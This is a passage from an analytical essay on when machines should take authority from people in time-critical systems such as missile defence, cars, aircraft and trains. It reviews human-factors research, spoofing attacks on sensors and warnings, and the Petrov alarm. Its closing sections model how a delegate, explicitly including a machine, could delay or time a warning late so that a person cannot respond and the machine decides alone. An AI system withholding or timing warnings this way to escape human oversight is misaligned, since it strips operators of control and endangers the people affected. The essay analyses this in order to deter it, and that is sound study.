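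Gopalaswamy and Dant object that Guetlein in effect describes a slider but doesn't say who moves it. Someone has to decide whether the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system may then carry out alone, which it must refuse, and what it does with a track that could be either a launch or debris. An adversary may also learn what moves the slider. Gopalaswamy and Dant regard these as questions of authority as much as engineering, and compare them with nuclear command, where governments have relied on doctrine and law.

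The word "accelerates" could refer to faster missiles, more missiles, or a worsening political crisis. Sensors can count missiles, so a rule could widen the machine's authority only when the number exceeds what the available teams can approve, which is 70 in the example. At or below that number, people would keep every decision. But a political crisis may last for weeks without a single launch, and the number of tracks then gives no reason to move the slider. If commanders move it anyway, they accept weeks of higher risk of a false activation at the time when one would be most dangerous. If they wait for the 71st missile, the mode has to change during the attack, so the change must be automatic.

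Directive 3000.09 addresses only part of the objection. A national shield does not fit easily under "local defense" of an installation or a ship, so an automatic mode for the orbiting interceptors would probably need senior approval, unless the deputy defence secretary waived it for urgent military need. The review, which takes place before development and before fielding, covers whether such a mode should exist and under what doctrine and training, but it leaves the decision to switch modes during a crisis to commanders. CSIS argues for broadening the definition of a weapon system to include software that combines sensor data and selects targets. Golden Dome's command software would then fall under the policy, whichever interceptors it controlled.

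Gopalaswamy and Dant want the government to write the rules first and to buy the decision software as a separate component with open interfaces. By their account, the government has signed agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies for prototype interceptors by 2028, but they find no award for the rule that connects sensor to weapon, for a model in which to rehearse it, or for a test of whether it works. They work in the defence industry and recommend giving the integration work to contractors already waiting for it, so the proposal has a commercial side, but the gap they describe is easy to check against the contracts.

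Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, which can issue a public warning seconds after a radar detection without anyone approving it. People wrote the rules in advance and refined them over thousands of real launches. A siren is much easier to automate than an interceptor, though, because a false alarm only sends people to a shelter for a few minutes. Israel's practice would also be hard to reproduce, because Golden Dome's rules for a mass attack could be tested only in simulations and exercises until such an attack happened.

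## What a person can do in the last few seconds

Patriot's automatic mode gives its operator a veto window of a few seconds. This amounts to real control only if the operator would stop a good share of the computer's mistakes. To do that, the operator has to respond before the window closes and also judge correctly in the time used:

chance of catching a mistake = P(responds in time) × P(recognises the mistake in the time used)

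An operator who responds too late has the same effect as one who agrees, because the machine acts either way. (The wearable defibrillator is unusual in that a patient's silence is itself evidence that they need the shock.)

### Windows of 3, 10 and 30 seconds

Suppose operators take a median of 6 s to look up, take in the situation and respond, and 1 in 20 takes more than 16 s. Response times often have a long tail of this kind, which a log-normal distribution describes well. The chance of responding within a window of T seconds is then:

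P(responds in time) = Φ(ln(T/6) / 0.6)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.6 sets the spread. For a window of 10 s, ln(10/6) is 0.51, dividing by 0.6 gives 0.85, and Φ(0.85) is 0.80.

The table adds invented rates for judgement, which improve with time. It covers 1,000 machine actions, of which 50 are mistakes.

| Veto window | Operator responds in time | Operator recognises a mistake | Mistakes stopped, out of 50 | Operator misjudges a correct action | Correct actions blocked, out of 950 |
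|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 12% | 30% | 2 | 20% | 23 |
| 10 s | 80% | 60% | 24 | 10% | 76 |
| 30 s | over 99% | 80% | 40 | 5% | 47 |

The operator stops about 4 per cent of the mistakes with a 3 s window, 48 per cent with 10 s and 80 per cent with 30 s, but also blocks some correct actions in each case. With 3 s, the veto does more good than harm only if a mistaken action is at least 13 times as bad as a blocked correct one. That ratio falls to about 3 with 10 s and 1.2 with 30 s. Shooting down an airliner could well be 13 times as bad as missing one chance to intercept a missile, so even a 3 s veto may be worth having, although it lets through 48 of the 50 mistakes.

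An operator who has been following events will respond faster. If the median response time is 2 s, 75 per cent of operators respond within the 3 s window. But if they still recognise only 30 per cent of the computer's mistakes, they stop fewer than a quarter of them. Being alert does not give them the flight schedule or radio contact that would show that the computer is wrong. If three actions need review in the same 10 s, the operator has little more than 3 s for each.

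In experiments by Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (*Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*), earlier false alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them slower to brake. A machine that often gives false alarms can therefore make its own veto window less effective.

### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have measured response times most thoroughly in automated driving. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulated automated car travelling at 70 mph to take back control with no hazard ahead. The median time was about 4.6 s, but individual times ranged from 2 s to nearly 26 s. When the same people had been reading, the median rose to about 6.1 s, close to the figure in the worked example.

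People react faster when a situation is more urgent. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies, many of which put an obstacle in the car's path, and found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 s to take back control from the automation. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took longer.

Drivers who take over quickly from an automated car often do so poorly. Gold and colleagues (2013) asked drivers to take over either 5 s or 7 s before reaching an obstacle. Those with 5 s decided sooner but drove worse, braking more and checking their mirrors less. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 s after resuming control before their steering became steady, so a driver who has both hands on the wheel after 3 s can still drive badly for another half-minute.

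Bainbridge (1983) argues that someone who takes over from a machine needs the manual skill to stabilise the process and must also work out what has gone wrong, but automation gives people little practice at either. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. French investigators concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had simply lost their airspeed readings. The aircraft hit the sea more than four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, far longer than any of the windows in the table, and all 228 people on board died.

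### The ten seconds in the UN rules

UN Regulation 157 requires a car with automated lane keeping to continue driving after it asks the driver to take over. The car must make the request more insistent within 4 s. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins to slow to a stop, normally no sooner than 10 s after the request.

Most drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study took over in less than ten seconds, though the slowest took longer. Ten seconds is much shorter than the 35 to 40 s that drivers needed to steady their steering. The rule therefore gives most people enough time to take the wheel, but not enough to return to driving normally.

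The regulation requires the car to cope without the driver in two situations. If the car can foresee the end of the stretch it can handle, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before that point without help. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 m in the 10 s window for a response and needs another 163 m to stop at 4 m/s², so it has to ask at least 524 m ahead. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself and may not simply hand control to the driver. The 10 s window is workable because a car can usually slow to a stop if the driver doesn't respond.

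A car could also adjust its request to the driver's condition. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, propose a statistical model that uses signs such as blinking and head position to estimate how alert the driver is and will be a few seconds later. The car then compares the expected results of driving itself, handing over and making an emergency stop. In their example, the car forecasts 5 s ahead in half-second steps. They say the forecast must cover at least the driver's reaction time plus a margin, and 5 s would be too short for more than half of the people who had been reading in Eriksson and Stanton's study. They tested the model only in simulation.

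### Accepting the machine's answer

A person who responds in time may simply accept what the machine proposes. Cummings (2004) calls this automation bias, a tendency to ignore contrary information, or not to look for it, once a computer has offered a solution. She argues that time pressure can make the bias worse, and therefore advises against high levels of automation for time-critical decisions in changing conditions, such as military command, where no decision aid is perfectly reliable.

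*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues that shows how the bias depends on what the aid displays. Participants in a simulated battle had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the aid listed possible pairings with facts such as distances. Three others recommended a choice by ranking all the pairings, showing the top three or naming the best one. The aid was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

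Correct recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. Wrong recommendations sharply reduced accuracy in all three versions that gave recommendations, but not in the version that gave only facts. The drop was larger with the aid that was right 80 per cent of the time, presumably because participants had less reason to doubt it.

A more reliable aid can still produce better results overall. Suppose one aid is right 80 per cent of the time and users catch 30 per cent of its errors, while another is right 60 per cent of the time and users catch 60 per cent of its errors. In 100 decisions, 14 errors get through with the first aid and 16 with the second. But users correct only 6 errors with the first aid, compared with 24 with the second, so they contribute much less to safety when the aid is more reliable. As machines improve, people with a veto are likely to catch a smaller share of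 the remaining mistakes.

Aids can also be too unreliable to help. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites research by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that aids that are right less than about 70 to 75 per cent of the time may be worse than none. People often keep using such aids to save effort for other tasks.

Learned models produce the same bias in experts. In an experiment published in 2025, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without advice from an AI system. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7 per cent of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The sample was small, and the results only partly support Cummings's argument about time pressure.

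Another 2025 experiment, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, is relevant to both parts of the veto calculation. Participants had to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed. For each one-point rise in workload above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to succeed, but workload did not predict how quickly they responded, so measuring only response times would have missed the effect. Participants also did better when they trusted the automation more than they usually did, which does not fit the simple idea that trust makes people careless. But this is a correlation, and people may trust a machine more when they are coping well.

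### Whether the machine should decide

Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) studied faults that allow little time for diagnosis. Participants ran a simulated process plant, and the researchers varied how reliably a computer diagnosed its faults. In some conditions participants managed the faults themselves, and in others the computer could take over. Participants were able to prevent unnecessary shutdowns but had difficulty controlling the plant while dealing with a fault. The researchers concluded that automation must have final authority when time is critical.

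The apparent contradiction with Cummings arises because the two sources consider different kinds of decision. A plant usually has a known safe state, and a needless shutdown mainly means lost production. A military commander may have no harmless option, because firing could hit a friendly aircraft and holding fire could let a missile through. The case for automatic authority is strongest where the machine can identify the hazard reliably and a false activation does little damage.

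Even where automatic authority is safer, people may lose confidence in it. Itoh and colleagues found that participants trusted the automation less when they disagreed with it, even if it was right. When it acted without letting them intervene, they kept trusting it if it was completely reliable, but their trust tended to fall if it was only highly reliable. Real machines are never completely reliable, so some loss of trust is likely.

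### Who should start the handover

With training and enough time, people can be good at deciding when to use automation. Harris, Hancock and colleagues (1995), in *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation*, gave participants a tracking task together with several monitoring and resource-management tasks. Those with seven hours of training did better when they could switch the tracking task between manual and automatic control as they chose than when it was always manual or always automatic. In earlier experiments, Harris and colleagues had found that this advantage was limited when work increased suddenly or people were tired.

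When a machine decides when to take over a task, people can lose track of who is doing it. Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, had 17 students keep two reservoirs at the right level while they watched a set of gauges and responded to a light. The computer could take over the gauge task. Overall performance was best when the computer took over after performance dropped on both the reservoirs and the secondary tasks, and the student decided when to take the gauges back. But the students then left the gauges to the computer much of the time. They also made more mode errors, responding to gauges the computer was already handling. These errors were especially common when the computer switched the automation both on and off.

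In a second experiment, the computer signalled when to switch but left the student to make the switch, which reduced mode errors. Montgomery also compared a fixed performance threshold with a rule that required performance to keep changing beyond the threshold. The second rule gave better results without heavy reliance on automation, but performance on a secondary task was slightly worse.

These tasks lasted minutes and nobody faced a crash, so the results are weak evidence about a 3 s veto. They are more relevant to choices people make earlier, such as when a crew changes the engagement mode. A computer could suggest the change while the crew still has time to consider it, and then show clearly which steps it has taken over.

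### Control in name only

Some critics regard a veto of a few seconds as supervision in name only, because the operator cannot reliably prevent the machine's mistakes but is still the obvious person to blame for them. Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include Air France 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

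A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, supports this argument but also shows a difficulty with it. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that the car detected her 5.6 s before impact but repeatedly misclassified her, and warned the operator with only 0.2 s left. Nobody can respond to a warning in 0.2 s. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

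However, the operator's job was to watch the road as well as answer warnings, and she had been looking down at a phone. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Watching the road would have given her more time to act than the warning did, but the design of the job made it hard to stay attentive. The NTSB also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter the inattention that long periods of monitoring tend to produce.

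### Control set in advance

An opposing view is that people control fast machines mainly by choosing modes, areas and rules beforehand, such as a safe corridor for friendly aircraft. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that governments limit autonomous weapons' targets, area and duration of use. It also called for effective supervision and timely intervention, so people can set limits in advance and still keep a veto.

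Research on Patriot crews supports a broad definition of control. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) defines supervisory control to include setting up the system for the mission, as well as monitoring it, responding and adapting to new conditions. The researchers asked 29 soldiers in interviews to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked first, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias ranked seventh, with 3.0.

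The low ranking for automation bias is weak evidence that the bias is rare, since people may not notice it in themselves. Drzymala and colleagues observed that soldiers who knew the system better seemed more concerned about it, though the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. The top-ranked problem weakens the case for relying on advance control, because a commander who does not understand what a setting does has not really chosen its consequences. Even a well-understood setting can be wrong for the attack that follows, as Patriot crews found in 2003.

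Exercises could test both views. An army could insert false tracks that look like missiles, vary the veto window from 3 to 30 s, and count how many mistaken engagements crews stop and how many correct ones they block. If crews stop hardly any mistakes in the time that combat allows, the critics are right about the veto. The army could then give other crews time to set rules before the same exercises, without telling them what would happen. If those rules prevent most of the mistakes, including in situations the crews did not expect, that would favour control in advance. If neither method works, nobody controls the machine well enough to use it in that mode.

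### Responsibility and authority

Inagaki and Sheridan link authority to responsibility and point out that a person who understands a situation perfectly may still have too little time to act. On this view, people should be held responsible according to the authority they can actually exercise, whatever their formal position. If a machine in effect decides in the last seconds, the people who designed it, set its threshold and chose its mode should answer for that decision.

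Inagaki and Sheridan also suggest combining automatic takeover with a way for the person to take back control, as with their example of the stiffened steering wheel. This returns some responsibility to the driver, but only as much as the time allows. A driver who has watched the mirror can reasonably be held responsible for overriding the wheel, but an operator with 3 s and no other source of information can hardly be held responsible for failing to override a missile launch.

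Under this principle, the operator and Uber share responsibility for the Tempe crash. The operator could have watched the road and was responsible for failing to. Uber decided how the software would respond to an object it could not reliably classify, and disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The operator had no authority over either choice.

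## False emergencies caused by error or by an adversary

A rule that gives a machine authority when little time is left before harm depends on an estimate of that time. If the estimate is too short (false urgency), the machine may act when nothing is wrong. Either faulty equipment or someone who wants the machine to act can cause this error.

### What goes into the estimate

Errors in distance and in speed shorten the decision window by different amounts. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 120 m ahead and can brake at 8 m/s². The time to impact is 6 s and the decision window is 4.75 s. If the sensors report half the true distance, the time to impact falls to 3 s and the window to 1.75 s. If they report twice the true speed, the time to impact also falls to 3 s, but the window shrinks to 0.5 s, because a car at 40 m/s needs 100 m to stop.

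The calculation of time left before harm does not account for an object's identity or intent, though these determine whether any harm is coming. An airliner flying towards a warship has a time to closest approach, just as a missile does.

| Input | Where it comes from | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Satellite navigation, radar, cameras, laser scanners, radio messages | Disturb the signals, stage a false object or send false messages |
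| Speed | Wheel sensors, or changes in position | Little about wheel sensors, but a false position also gives a false speed |
| Identity | Coded radio replies, appearance, flight schedules | Use a decoy that resembles something else |
| Intent | Course, behaviour, answers to radio calls | Behave like an attacker, or like a civilian |

Most of these inputs reach the machine as radio waves or light, which people nearby can imitate or disturb.

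Someone may fake an emergency to make the machine take its emergency action, to cut a person out of the decision, or to cause so many false alarms that people switch the system off. Interference not aimed at the machine can have the same effects.

### Trains and cars that stop for nothing

Polish railways use an old analogue system called Radio-stop, which lets staff halt all trains in an area by radio in an emergency. The signal means that there is no time to spare, and the trains brake automatically without any estimate of the time remaining.

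In August 2023, unauthorised people repeatedly sent the signal. Signals sent one night in the north-west delayed more than 20 services, according to Notes from Poland (2023). TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reports that false signals on 29 August had stopped 25 passenger trains in four regions by early afternoon. Authority did pass to the machine, but people soon took it back. The head of the track operator, PKP PLK, told Radio Kraków that dispatchers and drivers immediately checked whether a signal was genuine, and that trains moved off within minutes if it was not. If each of the 25 trains lost 15 minutes, the total delay was about six hours.

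Police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a police officer. A court detained both for three months and the force dismissed the officer, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023). In April 2025, Poland's internal security agency (ABW) caught a man who had been using false signals to stop trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year. In its notice, *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, the agency described a risk of a large-scale disaster, whereas the head of the rail operator PKP PLK had insisted in 2023 that such stops never affect safety. The operator could point to a record of short delays, while the agency was describing what might happen on a bridge. Poland's infrastructure ministry told parliament that the analogue system must stay until digital radio replaces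 it, but could not give a date (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025).

An attacker can stop a car by showing its sensors an image of something that is not there. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance unit. Both treated images shown for a few milliseconds as real objects. A false road sign inside a billboard advertisement made Tesla's Autopilot stop the car suddenly. The hardware is now several years old, so the result does not show how current cars would respond.

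Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary mirrors to create a false obstacle in the laser scans of a self-driving test vehicle. The computer calculated a critically short time to collision and made an emergency stop. The braking rule worked correctly, but the time to collision it used was wrong. Mirrors could also hide a real traffic cone, in which case the estimate of remaining time is too long and the machine does not act when it should.

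A staged object deceives the learned model that many cars use to recognise obstacles. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) points out that such an object exploits what the model is designed to do and can look authentic to people too. Better recognition alone may therefore not solve the problem. Waiting for more evidence filters out many accidental false alarms but does little against an image that stays in place until the car reaches it.

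Radio links between cars could spread a false emergency. *PHANTOM* (2025) describes how one car that brakes for a false obstacle would send emergency messages to vehicles within 300 m, which might then brake or change route. An attacker may not even need a false obstacle. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), which offers 76 configurable attacks for testing in simulation, notes that an authorised sender can still report false positions, speeds or events. Credentials identify the sender but don't verify the content of the message. This research shows what is possible on test vehicles and in simulation, but gives little evidence of how often it happens on public roads.

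### False warnings in the cockpit

Like Auto GCAS, the terrain warning system on a modern airliner checks the flight path against a stored map, but it can only warn the crew. The aircraft's position often comes from satellite navigation. If interference makes that position wrong, the system may check the flight path against the wrong part of the map and issue a false "pull up" warning.

Interference with satellite navigation has increased since February 2022, especially around conflict zones. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, reports false pull-up warnings during cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some crews responded with steep climbs that they had not coordinated. Pull-up warnings take priority over traffic alerts, so a crew that climbs in response to a false warning may not get a timely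 alert about an aircraft above. The interference can give an aircraft a false position that persists after it leaves the affected area, and no cockpit alert identifies interference as the cause. EASA does not currently consider the problem an unsafe condition that would justify mandatory orders.

Bandieri (2024), in *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Vulnerabilities*, a talk about EASA's work, says the interference most likely comes from electronic warfare. Airliners are probably not the intended target, but an army trying to misdirect enemy drones can unintentionally make an airliner climb.

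The pilots flew the aircraft throughout these false alarms, so no authority passed to the machine. But pilots train to obey a pull-up warning immediately, so leaving the decision to them is only a weak check on the machine.

False traffic warnings are possible too, because TCAS relies on radio replies that contain no proof of who sent them. On 21 January, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) published two weaknesses in TCAS II. An attacker could use the first to put non-existent aircraft on a crew's display and possibly trigger resolution advisories. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-9310* (2025), a public record of this weakness, lists no known exploitation. The second affects older transponders and lets an attacker switch off resolution advisories, according to Tenable's *CVE-2024-11166* (2025). CISA considered both attacks unlikely outside a laboratory.

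Less than six weeks later, real crews near Washington received false advisories that no attack had caused. According to a letter from two senior Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), there were ten false resolution advisories and three abandoned landings near Reagan National Airport in the first week of March. A collision there had killed 67 people in January, so the crews had good reason to take the warnings seriously.

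According to the letter, the FAA traced the alerts to an anti-drone system that the Secret Service had operated outside agreed limits and without notifying the FAA. Senator Ted Cruz also blamed the Navy, telling a Senate hearing that it and the Secret Service had tested the equipment on a frequency similar to the one TCAS uses, despite an FAA warning (Fortune, 2025). FlightGlobal reports that the FAA's acting head confirmed Cruz's account, but Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports the Secret Service's denial.

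A resolution advisory shifts authority away from controllers, who must stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reports one. A false advisory has the same effect. *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016) warns that an attacker could achieve much of this effect by sending false reports of advisories to ground stations, without deceiving any aircraft. Since the international rule depends on the pilot's own report, false data alone would probably confuse controllers more than it would stop them from directing the aircraft.

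### How pilots lose trust in a warning

*Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019) studied how repeated false warnings affect pilots. Thirty pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 flew a simulator while false alerts went off.

When a false terrain warning sounded shortly before landing, 20 of the 30 pilots broke off the approach and generally described the choice as automatic. On the next approach, only one of those 20 did so again, while 11 switched the warning system off and eight ignored it and landed. None of the 12 pilots who switched it off at some point would have trusted it later in the flight.

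The results for TCAS were no better. After an average of four or five false resolution advisories, most pilots switched it to a mode that shows traffic but gives no advice on how to avoid it. In all, 26 of the 30 gave up resolution advisories, and 11 of them ended with TCAS on standby, where it does not detect traffic. Three of the remaining four also suspected that the advisories were false but considered it riskier to turn them off. The fourth did not know that a reduced mode existed.

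The early alarms caused needless manoeuvres and the later ones led pilots to remove their own protection, so the same attack served two of an attacker's aims. The pilots knew that the study was about cyberattacks, which may have made them quicker to suspect the equipment, but all 30 said they would respond to the TCAS alerts in the same way in a real aircraft.

### Decoys and saturation

A decoy is a real object, so the radar may measure its position and speed correctly even though its identity is false. On the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, American forces sent drones and decoys towards Iraqi air defences. Iraqi crews switched on their radars and fired at them, which exposed the radars to anti-radiation missiles. More recently, Russia has mixed cheap decoy drones with armed ones in its attacks on Ukraine.

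Enough decoys can also shift decisions from the operator to the machine. In the earlier example of a ship under attack, one operator had time to approve engagements with three fast missiles. Suppose three real missiles arrive with seven decoys that the crew cannot tell apart from them. Three approvals will then cover an average of 0.9 real missiles. The captain has good reason to switch to the automatic mode, which can engage all ten if the ship has enough interceptors. If the captain switches, the attacker has removed the operator from each decision without interfering with the ship's computer, and an airliner nearby loses whatever protection the operator's judgement gave it. Golden Dome could face the same problem on a larger scale if an adversary learns what raises its level of automation.

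Saturation with real missiles has a similar effect, but the urgency is genuine. It can also exhaust the defence. Gopalaswamy and Dant note that warships in the Red Sea defeated hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times more than the drones. An automatic mode that fires at every decoy uses up interceptors even faster.

### When an alarm is still worth obeying

Even rare deception can make an alarm much less likely to be real. Suppose a warning system gives 120 alarms in a million flights and 100 of them are real, so an alarm has an 83 per cent chance of being real. If someone then fakes an emergency on one flight in 10,000, this adds 100 false alarms and reduces the chance to 100/220, or 45 per cent.

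An attacker is unlikely to spread the fake alarms evenly. If all 100 fall on the same 10,000 flights in one region, where there would normally be about one real alarm, the chance that an alarm is real drops to 1 per cent in that region and stays at 83 per cent everywhere else.

Whether anyone should still act on the alarm depends on how much harm a false activation would do. The table applies the earlier rule, p > C / (C + L), with invented ratios and the same three probabilities for each sector.

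| Action | Harm of ignoring a real alarm, compared with a false activation | Act above | 83% | 45% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a train | 10,000 times as bad | 0.01% | Act | Act | Act |
| Make an aircraft climb or descend | 1,000 times as bad | 0.1% | Act | Act | Act |
| Fire an interceptor | Equally bad | 50% | Act | Hold | Hold |

A false stop usually costs a train only some delay.

A false manoeuvre in an aircraft is more dangerous, as the injuries in the Japan Airlines near miss showed. It is still right to obey a single advisory that has a 1 per cent chance of being real, but after four false advisories on one flight, the next is almost certainly false too. If only one flight in 10,000 has a real conflict, the chance that this advisory is real is around 0.01 per cent, which is below the threshold for obeying it. By this reckoning, the simulator pilots who turned down TCAS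 acted reasonably, but the attacker would still have left them without protection against a real conflict.

Deception can do the most harm in air defence, because it can lead crews to fire or hold fire wrongly, and an attacker can benefit from either mistake. Crews who keep firing may kill the people in a friendly aircraft or an airliner, and the other side may treat the shot as an attack and respond. If they hold fire, a real missile may get through.

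### The missile warning of 1983

Nuclear forces face the most extreme version of this choice. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm.

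Petrov later explained that a real American attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Even so, he described his decision as a guess with roughly even odds of being right.

Even odds that an attack is real would justify firing an interceptor if firing at a false alarm and failing to fire at a real attack were equally bad, but they are far too low to justify a nuclear launch. A Soviet launch in return would not have stopped the incoming missiles. It could only have punished the attacker or kept Soviet missiles from being destroyed on the ground, while a launch after a false alarm would have started a nuclear war.

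Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the satellites' false alarm. No adversary was involved. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm. Authority never passed to a machine. Petrov could not order a launch himself, and his report would have gone to leaders who still had to decide. Much of the story rests on his recollections, and nobody knows what those leaders would have done if he had reported the alarm as a real attack.

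## Creating time pressure from inside the system

People or machines inside a system can reduce the time left before harm, for example by warning late or by leaving too few people to respond. The resulting time pressure is real, unlike in a faked emergency, where an attacker shortens only the machine's estimate of the remaining time. It is still manufactured urgency, because someone inside the system caused or allowed it. Whether anyone has a reason to do so depends on who gains authority when time runs short and whether they can affect how much time is left.

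Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, analyse this problem for companies by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But a boss who knows little about the options does better to approve the subordinate's proposal than to guess, so the subordinate has real authority. For example, company directors who take no interest until they receive the annual report usually have to accept it as it stands.

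Urgency shifts real authority to the subordinate because checking takes time. In the model, a project earns money from the day it starts until a rival product makes it obsolete. Each day of checking costs a day's profit, while finding a better project pays off only over the days that remain. If interest is left out and the chance of success per day is constant, the boss should keep checking only while:

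time remaining > α / [(1 − α) × h]

Here α is the share of the best possible profit that the boss expects from an unchecked proposal, and h is the chance per day of finding out which project is best. If α is 0.8 and h is 0.1, the limit is 40 days, so a project with 40 days or fewer to run gets no checking and one with 60 days gets up to 20 days of it. Greater trust reduces checking just as greater urgency does. If α rises to 0.9, the boss approves any project with 90 days or fewer left without checking it.

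Aghion and Tirole then ask whether a subordinate would delay a proposal to escape scrutiny. A subordinate who wants what the boss wants has no reason to, but one with other aims might. A boss who understands this may treat lateness as a warning sign and look harder, so the delay can backfire. They do not analyse this formally. In a safety system the boss's defence is weaker, because a person with 3 s left has no time to look harder and can only investigate afterwards.

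### When delay pays

A simple model with invented numbers shows what restrains a delegate, which could be a person, a company or a machine. The delegate detects a hazard 40 s before the last effective moment and gains authority when 10 s remain. If it warns at once, a person has 30 s to decide. If it stays silent until the threshold, it decides alone. Delay pays the delegate if:

value of deciding > share of harm borne × added expected harm + chance of discovery × penalty

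Suppose the delegate can get to make a decision by delaying, and that making it is worth 5 to the delegate. Delay raises the chance of an accident from 1 to 3 per cent, and an accident does 1,000 of harm, so the expected harm rises by 20. The delegate bears a tenth of that, or 2, and faces a 5 per cent chance of a penalty of 20, which adds 1. By delaying, the delegate therefore gains 5 and expects to lose 3, while everyone else bears an expected loss of 18.

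| Term | Starting value | Delay stops paying at | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of deciding | 5 | 3 or less | Whoever sets pay, targets or training rewards |
| Share of harm the delegate bears | 10% | 20% or more | Legislators and courts, through liability rules |
| Chance of discovery | 5% | 15% or more | Regulators and investigators, by requiring records |
| Penalty | 20 | 60 or more | Employers, regulators and courts |
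| Added chance of an accident | 2 percentage points | 4 points or more | Engineers |

Engineers usually change the last of these terms in a way that encourages delay. The better a machine performs in the final seconds, the less risk a late handover adds, and the less that risk deters delay. If the machine never failed, only the penalty would deter the delegate from delaying. Delay would then cause no accidents, but it would still take the decision away from the person.

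A delegate can also create time pressure by warning late instead of staying silent. In the earlier example of veto windows, only 12 per cent of operators responded within 3 s. A delegate that warns with 13 s left gives the person exactly 3 s to respond. It still decides 88 per cent of the cases that silence would have let it decide, and it can show investigators that it gave a warning.

### Operators who leave the machine in charge

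An operator who leaves a system in automatic mode gives up authority, so the motive cannot be the value of making decisions. The operator has less work and perhaps takes less blame. But an operator who has stopped following events has little more than the veto window to respond when something looks wrong, even if the hazard was visible much earlier.

Patriot crews in 2003 relied on the automatic mode in roughly this way, but Hawley's account attributes this to their training and orders, not their own benefit. A heavier penalty for the crews would not have changed their training or orders, and it could have made them rely on the automatic mode more. If an operator answers for every mistaken approval while the manufacturer answers for the automatic mode's mistakes, the operator's safest course is to leave the machine in charge.

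### Designers who set late warnings

Designers decide how early a warning comes. They have a good reason to make it late, since waiting reduces false alarms, but they may also want to keep people from overriding the machine. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the boss's may withhold useful information, because a well-informed boss overrules more often. Similarly, a company confident in its software might prefer that a driver learn of a hazard too late to interfere.

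In the Uber crash in Tempe, the warning came late. The NTSB found that the software held back its response for one second after it detected an emergency. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, not to give the machine more authority. When the delay ended, 0.2 s remained before impact. The machine gained no authority from the wait, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard if a crash was by then unavoidable.

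One way to tell the two motives apart is to check whether waiting makes the warning more accurate, as it does in the earlier table of warning and braking times. If a later warning is no more accurate than an earlier one, the designer needs another explanation for the wait.

Investigators of the accidents described so far did not find that anyone had delayed a warning to gain authority. That is only weak evidence that nobody does it, because the investigators were looking for the causes of particular accidents, and a designer with that motive could always justify the delay as a way to avoid false alarms.

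### Cutting people or distance

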